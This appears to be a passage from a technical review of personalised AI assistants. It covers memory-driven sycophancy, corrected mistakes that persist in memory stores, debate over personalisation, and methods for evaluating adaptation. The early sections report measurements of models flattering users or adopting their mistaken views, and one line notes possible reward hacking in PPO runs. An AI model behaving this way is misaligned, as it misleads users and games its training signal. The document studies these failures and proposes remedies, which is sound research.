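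They distinguish two kinds of sycophancy. Agreement sycophancy means being too agreeable or flattering. To test it, they adapted ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged that the person asking was in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic only if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. GPT‑4o made this judgement and matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5 per cent of the time.

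| Model | Sycophantic with no context | Change with past conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT‑4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT‑5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

After the 45-point rise, Gemini failed to mention the user's fault in roughly 75 per cent of answers, up from 30 per cent. The profile may not be the whole cause, because it came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Even conversations that contained nothing about the user raised agreement by 5 points for GPT‑4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. GPT‑5.1's result suggests that the effect is avoidable, though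 the study doesn't show how.

Perspective sycophancy means presenting a subject from the user's point of view. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT‑4.1 Mini each explained a possible government policy on topics such as immigration and taxes, and participants rated how closely each answer matched their politics on a four-point scale. Past conversations alone did not significantly change the ratings, which rose only when the model could infer the participant's politics. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT‑4.1 Mini when the model guessed very accurately than when it made no guess.

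An assistant that knows little about a user's politics can still flatter her about a quarrel with a friend. Removing political details from her profile would at most reduce perspective sycophancy.

### How a corrected mistake survives in memory

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a user's mistake enters a memory system. Its benchmark, MIST, has 598 questions on science, medicine and morality. For each question, a simulated user first discusses the subject with an assistant and expresses a mistaken view. Later, a model answers the question with the full conversation, with memories extracted from it, or with neither. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions that the model answers correctly without context but answers with the user's mistaken view when given the conversation or the memories.

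GPT‑5.2's rate on moral questions was 5.7 per cent with the full conversation, 18.1 per cent with Zep, 34.3 per cent with MemOS and 41.2 per cent with Mem0. On science and medicine, it was 1.1 per cent with the full conversation and no more than 3.7 per cent with any memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6 per cent with the full conversation to 40.2 per cent with Mem0.

The moral questions had only two options, and their source excluded norms that people marked as controversial, so most people would consider the user's view wrong. Even so, the science results are a better guide to questions like the one about mortgages, where the answer can be calculated.

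Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the increase to extraction, which often stores what the user said and drops the assistant's correction. If the assistant corrected the new user about the interest-only loan, Mem0 might store only that she considers such loans cheaper. Mem0 stored an average of 1.3 short entries per conversation on the moral questions. Compact facts helped a small model act on users' real preferences, but they seem to make it just as easy to act on users' mistakes.

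Zep's rate on moral questions fell from 24.8 to 15.7 per cent in conversations where the assistant criticised the mistaken view instead of supporting it, but Mem0's stayed at about 42 per cent. When the simulated user also accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9 per cent. The memory systems work well when a user admits a mistake, but many people end a conversation without doing so.

Bensal and colleagues tried three remedies on Mem0, with GPT‑5.2 writing the answers. They also checked recall with a multiple-choice version of LoCoMo.

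| Memory given to the model | Sycophancy, science and medicine | Sycophancy, moral questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Mem0, with a warning that memories may be opinions or mistakes | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Mem0, also extracting from the assistant's messages | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| A summary of the whole conversation | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summary worked best because it kept both sides of the conversation, and it was no longer than a typical set of memories. However, this method cannot reconcile new information with old summaries, so it may work less well as a history grows. To make Mem0 extract memories from the assistant's messages, the researchers labelled those messages as the user's, so the store often recorded the mistake and its correction as one contradictory belief.

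### The case for personal preferences and the objections to it

These failures raise the question of whether models should adapt to individuals at all. Gârbacea argues that they should, because any way of combining conflicting preferences favours some people over others. She cites Arrow's theorem, according to which no rule for combining individual rankings into a collective one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. She acknowledges that the theorem's conditions do not apply directly to RLHF, so it supports her argument only by analogy.

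Her stronger point is that the same people lose repeatedly. Suppose 60 per cent of users want a direct style, 60 per cent want a formal one and 60 per cent want detail, and these preferences are independent. A default that follows the majority on all three fully suits only about 22 per cent of users (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

Gârbacea claims that personalisation would help people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. Current systems do not achieve this. Participants in the memory study often preferred the answer that ignored their memories, and in PrefDisco personalised answers scored below generic ones in 29.0 per cent of the combinations of model and task. Her argument is a reason to want personalisation, but any particular system must still be shown to be better than the default.

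One objection to personalization is that a model that learns a user's beliefs will keep confirming them, which would give the user fewer reasons to reconsider and could make their present preferences permanent. Gârbacea replies that many people do not want this, and that a system can learn that preference too, or satisfy preferences only as far as a requirement for diverse viewpoints allows. She adds that pooled training also narrows opinion, citing a study in which extensive use of language models produced nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. Jain and colleagues measured a modest increase in perspective sycophancy, but after only two weeks of use. None of these studies tested whether the proposed requirement for diverse viewpoints works.

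A detailed profile could also help a model manipulate the user. Gârbacea replies that a uniform model influences people too, by making them more alike. This is true, but it leaves much of the objection unanswered, because a uniform model can have that influence without any information about a person's weaknesses.

Some users have harmful preferences, such as wanting misinformation. Gârbacea proposes limiting what personalisation can change. Any user could adjust style, tone, length, format and level of expertise. Personalisation on value-laden and sensitive subjects would require safeguards, including openness about what the system is doing and control by the user. Accuracy, safety-critical information and protection from harm would stay the same for everyone. This handles a request for false medical claims, but the categories can overlap. For example, a preference for short answers is about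 style, but it also affects safety if the assistant shortens an answer by omitting a warning that two medicines are dangerous together.

Privacy is harder to protect because a system can infer what a user never states. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT‑4.1 Mini described the politics of 71 per cent of participants at least somewhat accurately from their everyday questions. Gârbacea proposes collecting as little as possible and letting users see, correct and delete what the system has learned. If a user deletes a line from a profile but the system keeps the conversations behind it, the system can make the same inference again, so users must be able to delete those conversations too.

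Inference can also turn into stereotyping. Suppose 70 per cent of retired people in a provider's data prefer explanations without technical terms. A system that assumes this of every retired user will be wrong about 30 per cent of them and may insult a retired engineer. Gârbacea suggests that a system should track its uncertainty, ask when it is unsure, and let users' statements override its inferences. Unwarranted assumptions had a negative weight in the memory study, which suggests that users would welcome such caution. But learning from earlier users, as CAPE does, depends on generalising from some people to others. This is easier to defend for the length of an answer, where a mistake does little harm, than for guesses about health, religion or politics.

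### A rule for using stored information

The right use of a stored entry depends on whether it records a fact about the user's situation, a taste or an opinion. An allergy changes which meal is safe. A taste for short answers changes how the assistant should explain a mortgage, but an opinion about mortgages does not change what one costs. A memory system can apply this distinction before the model sees anything:

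1. Include a fact about the user if ignoring it could make the answer unsafe or useless to her, and let it govern.
2. Include a taste only if it fits this request, and let it affect only the form of the answer. What she asks for now overrides what the system has stored.
3. Leave out her opinions and self-image when she asks what is true or whether she acted well. If the answer has to address an earlier mistake of hers, include the correction with it.
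4. Leave out everything else. A reminder to judge relevance was not enough in RPEval, and a model can't misuse an entry that isn't in its prompt.

If the system can't tell whether a user's taste is relevant, it should leave it out, because people liked answers that didn't use memories about as much as answers that did. If it is unsure whether an allergy is relevant, it should ask or give the safer answer, because a wrong guess could hurt the user.

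Nobody has tested these steps together, and the third is the hardest to automate because one sentence can contain both a fact and an opinion. For important questions, a developer can also have the assistant write a second answer without any context and compare the two, as Jain and colleagues suggest. If the assistant approves of the new user's interest-only mortgage only when it has her profile, it should use the calculation from the second answer and shorten it to suit her.

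## Measuring whether the adaptation worked

The assistant now explains mortgages to the new user in four sentences with a calculation, and she prefers this to the six paragraphs that everyone else gets. Her preference doesn't yet show that the system has adapted to her, because most people might prefer the shorter answer too. If they do, the provider should change the default instead of storing anything about her.

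### What each measure records

The easiest measure to compute is how accurately the system predicts user choices that the developer has hidden from it. The highest possible score is below 100 per cent because people are inconsistent. If a user picks the answer she prefers 80 per cent of the time, even a perfect estimate of her preferences predicts only 80 per cent of her choices.

Asking people to choose again gives a rough estimate of this limit. In the study of people's own ChatGPT memories, participants repeated 74 per cent of their choices a few days later. At that rate, the best possible accuracy is about 85 per cent if people are equally consistent on every pair, and 74 per cent if they are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest.

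Accuracy ignores how confident each prediction was, but log loss takes this into account:

log loss = average of −ln(probability the system gave to the choice the user made)

Suppose the new user picks the brief answer in eight of ten pairs. The table compares three systems that each make the same prediction every time.

| Probability given to the brief answer | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
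| 0.5 | 50% (guessing) | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 80% | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 80% | 0.93 |

The last two systems are equally accurate, but the overconfident one has a higher log loss than a system with no information about the user. It would also stop asking questions too early. A system is calibrated if the choices it gives a probability of 0.8 happen 80 per cent of the time. Calibration alone doesn't show that the system has learned anything about an individual. If 60 per cent of all users prefer long answers, a system that gives every user a 0.6 probability of preferring them is perfectly calibrated.

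None of these measures tests the answers the system writes. A win rate does, but it depends on the competing answer and the judge, and it doesn't show why the judge preferred one answer. An average win rate can also hide harm to some users. If adapted answers win 90 per cent of comparisons for half of users and 40 per cent for the other half, the average is 65 per cent.

A developer can also test scenarios where a preference applies but isn't mentioned. The paired recall and behaviour tests showed that models often fail to act on preferences they can state. For the new user, one scenario could be a question about pensions, where the answer should be short and include a calculation. Another could be a condolence letter, which should not include one. Without the second scenario, the test would not detect a system that puts calculations everywhere.

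### Four comparisons

Each of these measures needs something to compare the adapted system with. Four comparisons separate the possible reasons for a good result.

| Compare the adapted system with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| The system with no information about the user | The whole effect, including any general improvement |
| The same system with another user's information | How much depends on the information being hers |
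| A plain prompt containing the same information | What the method adds to prompting |
| A prompt with a true description of the user | How much room for improvement is left |

A true description exists for simulated users. For a real person, the nearest substitute is a description that she has written or corrected herself.

Results from Singh and colleagues show that a generally better answer can be mistaken for a personalised one. FSPO had a win rate of 82.6 per cent on simulated users, but a model trained only on pooled choices won 72.4 per cent. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these win rates correspond to reward gaps of 1.56 and 0.96. The difference of about 0.6 implies that FSPO would win only about 64 per cent of direct comparisons with the pooled model.

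The result of a comparison with another user's information depends on who that user is. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort news articles into 15 categories using six earlier articles from the same user. Small components trained on many users' data passed this history to the model, whose weights stayed fixed. The researchers then replaced or removed the history.

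| History given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched for category and content | 78.4% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |
| None, removed only for the test | 74.5% |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% |

With the user's own history, the model was only 2.3 points more accurate than a model trained to work without one. Swapping in a random user's history lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, but this overstates the benefit of personalisation because most of the drop came from the damage an unsuitable history does. The subject of the articles explains much of this damage. When the model saw only the category labels of the six articles, a user's own labels still beat a random user's by 8.7 points.

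In a separate experiment, Romanova and colleagues trained on half of the users and tested on both halves. For users in the training data, using their own history instead of a similar user's improved results by 3.2 points. For new users the improvement was 0.65 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.1 to 2.2, so it may be zero. A small test on film tags with new users, based on a single training run, gave 50.0 per cent accuracy with the user's own history, 50.1 with a similar user's, 49.6 with a random user's and 45.1 with no history. The histories may have helped mainly by showing the model what the task looks like.

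A developer should therefore choose another user who asks about the same subjects but has different tastes. For the new user, this could be someone who also asks about loans and pensions but likes long answers. If the two users had the same tastes, the swap would make little difference even if the system worked perfectly. *Less Is Personal* (2026) replaces individual records with another user's records that match them in content and relevance, and also reports results for random swaps. If a method involves training, the comparison model without user information needs its own training too. In the news task, removing the history only for the test would have made the gain look like 4.8 points instead of 2.3.

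### Test pairs that differ in more than personal fit

General quality can also affect the measurement through the test data. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether a reward model can tell which of two answers suits a particular user. Its 2,830 questions, each from a different user, are about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question comes with a personal rubric, a list of about five points that the user wants the answer to cover.

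Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question: a chosen answer that had to cover the points in the rubric, and a rejected answer that had to avoid them. For example, the rubric for a question about a problem at work includes communication with a supervisor. The chosen answer encourages the user to talk to their supervisor, and the rejected one keeps to technical matters. A reward model is right if it scores the chosen answer higher.

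| Scorer | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| InternLM2 7B, a reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, given the rubric | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

The first four rows come from models that had no information about the user. Their scores, the best of which is 75.9 per cent, therefore measure how often the chosen answer is also the one people in general would prefer. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between personal and general preferences. Their data don't quite support their claim that the answers in a pair differ only in personal fit. Human annotators rated the rejected answers 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. Simple classifiers given only features of style, such as sentence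 length, identified the chosen answer 61 to 65 per cent of the time.

A developer can learn more from the benchmark by running the same scorer with and without the user's information. Adding the user's past questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to predict a rubric from those questions restored the lost accuracy and often raised it above the original level. Among reward models trained for personalisation, a profile of the user helped in 12 of 15 cases with an 8-billion-parameter model, but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

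Ma and colleagues also asked whether a good benchmark score predicts better answers. They used each of six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a small language model, and also to train that language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. A larger model then checked the answers against the users' rubrics. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation.

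Both figures are higher than those for two older sets of personalised test pairs, which reached at most 0.14. However, with only six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The least accurate reward model on the benchmark came second in both tests. The PPO runs had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, so reward hacking may have affected them. In those runs, two of the six reward models left the language model worse than before. A developer who wants to guide decoding with a reward model should test the resulting answers and not rely on the reward model's benchmark score.

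### Which datasets contain real choices

PRISM, LaMP and PersonalLLM offer data on individual users, but only PRISM contains real people's choices between chatbot answers. It covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries and records their backgrounds and stated preferences. Many of the conversations concern values or controversial subjects, so a method that does well on PRISM may have learned people's opinions more than their taste in explanations.

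LaMP contains records of what real people wrote or did, such as news articles and film tags. These can be used to test whether a model predicts a person's behaviour, but they don't include users' comparisons of two answers. PersonalLLM, by Zollo and colleagues, simulates users by combining the scores of existing reward models in different proportions. This makes it easy to collect many choices from each user, but the simulated users can disagree only in ways that those reward models do.

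Real choices are much harder to predict than simulated ones. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on PRISM participants who were not in the training data, using conversations that were not in their histories. A model judge correctly predicted 56.3 per cent of choices with no information about the participant, and 59.4 per cent with a description that the paper's method inferred from the participant's past choices. LoRe scored 52 to 54 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for new users in a simulation.

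Zhang and colleagues also compared accuracy on conversations similar to a participant's past ones with accuracy on conversations about other subjects. Accuracy on the unfamiliar subjects was 4 points lower for their own method and 14 and 18 points lower for two others. A test that draws a user's examples and test questions from the same subject can therefore make a method look far better than it will be in use.

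### Whether simulated users and model judges agree with people

Most results on adaptation rely on language models that play users or judge answers on users' behalf. Studies that compare these judges with people report very different levels of agreement, largely because the studies ask people different questions.

*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports 90 per cent agreement between a model judge and the majority of nine annotators. The annotators were graduate students, not the users themselves. They read a user's profile and picked the answer that seemed more personalised and useful. The result shows that the model and the annotators usually agree on which answer fits a profile, but both could be wrong about the user.

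*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses 4,200 judgements collected from 32 trained annotators, who could prefer either of two answers or neither. The study tested how well four models could predict each annotator's judgements from up to eight of that annotator's earlier ones, sometimes with an explanation or a record of how the annotator had used the interface. The table compares the result with the others.

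| What the model had to match | What the model knew | Agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' ratings of answers against a rubric (Ma and colleagues) | The same rubric | 97.5% | 50% |
| Outsiders' choices from a profile (*Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*) | The same profile | 90.1% | 50% |
| PRISM participants' own choices (Zhang and colleagues) | A description inferred from past choices | 59.4% | 50% |
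| Annotators' own choices, with a neutral option (He and colleagues) | One to eight past choices | 48–51% | 33% |

Predictions were more accurate with an annotator's own examples than with another annotator's, by 2.8 points on which answer was less harmful and 4.4 points on which was more helpful. But the models did not significantly beat a rule that always guesses the annotator's most common response. Explanations helped most: with eight examples and the annotators' spoken reasons for them, the best overall setup reached 58 per cent accuracy on harmlessness and 56 per cent on helpfulness. All four models are at least a year old. The highest possible score is unknown because He and colleagues did not ask the annotators to judge the same pairs twice.

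An earlier study, *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024), suggests that a judge's errors often come from the description of the user. Models that judged from a short persona agreed poorly with the people it described, but outsiders given the same task did about as well as the models. Agreement rose above 80 per cent when the researchers kept only the cases where the model's stated confidence was high. A developer could filter a judge's verdicts this way, but the cases kept are probably the easy ones, so a win rate based on them doesn't represent all requests.

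A developer also needs to know how much a judge relies on its information about the user. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,000 requests from users of a Chinese assistant with short profiles covering features such as age, region and education. It checks both a model judge and a simulated user against real people's feedback and behaviour, with and without the profile, to isolate what the profile contributes. That comparison alone can't show whether the judge uses the profile's content or would respond the same way to any profile. A study should therefore test the judge, as well as the assistant, with another user's information.

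Simulated users have the same limits, since a model that plays a user also works from a description. For example, TutorDuel's simulated students matched two researchers' guesses about what a described student would choose. That agreement is not evidence of what real students would choose. Simulated users are still useful for finding faults in a method, because their true preferences are known. If a method can't recover those preferences when the simulated user is consistent, it is unlikely to work for real users, who are less consistent.

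### How many people a study needs

Studies with real people are usually small, and their precision is easy to overestimate. Suppose 50 people each compare 11 pairs of answers, and the adapted answer wins 68 per cent of the time. If all 550 judgements were independent, the standard error would be √(0.68 × 0.32 / 550), or 2.0 percentage points.

But one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. Someone who likes the adapted style will choose it repeatedly, so her eleventh judgement adds less information than the first judgement of a new person. With m judgements from each person and a correlation of ρ between judgements by the same person, the standard error grows by a factor of

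√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With m = 11 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is √2, so the standard error rises to 2.8 points and the 95 per cent interval widens from 64–72 to 62–74 per cent. The 550 judgements give as much information as 275 independent ones. Doubling the number of questions per person would lower the standard error to 2.5 points, while doubling the number of people would lower it to 2.0.

The example has the same number of people and questions as the human study of FSPO, but the formula requires the actual number of judgements for each comparison. Singh and colleagues report a win rate of 68.2 per cent over the untrained model, with a margin of 1.93 points and a p-value of 5.65 × 10⁻⁹. The margin is consistent with roughly 550 independent judgements, but the p-value is consistent with only about 250. This may be because the 550 comparisons were divided between the two competing models. If each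 person made five judgements against the untrained model and ρ was 0.1, the standard error would be 3.5 points, and the win rate would still be clearly above 50 per cent.

Detecting small differences takes many more people. Suppose answers written from a user's own information really win 55 per cent of comparisons with answers written from someone else's. With 11 judgements per person and ρ = 0.1, a study needs about 140 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

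### A minimum evaluation protocol

A developer who wants to know whether a system adapts to new users can combine these checks in one study:

1. Recruit people whose data played no part in training, including the training of any shared prior, summariser or reward model. Let the system learn from the few choices or statements it would have in real use.
2. Test each person on familiar subjects and on new ones, and report the results separately. If the new user's examples were about finance, ask her about cooking or travel too.
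3. For each question, write answers under all four comparisons with the same underlying model. Take the other user's information from someone who asks about similar subjects.
4. Have the users themselves judge the answers in random order, without knowing which is which, and let them say that two are about equally good. Ask about correctness and personal fit separately, as *Less Is Personal* does, so that a pleasant style can't hide a mistake.
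5. Include requests that the stored preferences should not affect, and check that the facts in the answers stay the same.
6. Bring people back a few weeks later. Repeat some of the old pairs to measure how consistent their choices are, and add new questions to find out whether the adaptation still helps.
7. Report log loss if the system predicts choices, and win rates with standard errors that allow for repeated judgements by the same person. Also report how many people the adaptation made worse off.

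If the budget allows only one study with real people, that study should compare answers based on the user's own information with answers the same system bases on another user's information. Before the study, the developer can use a model judge to narrow down the candidate methods, after measuring how often the judge agrees with users.
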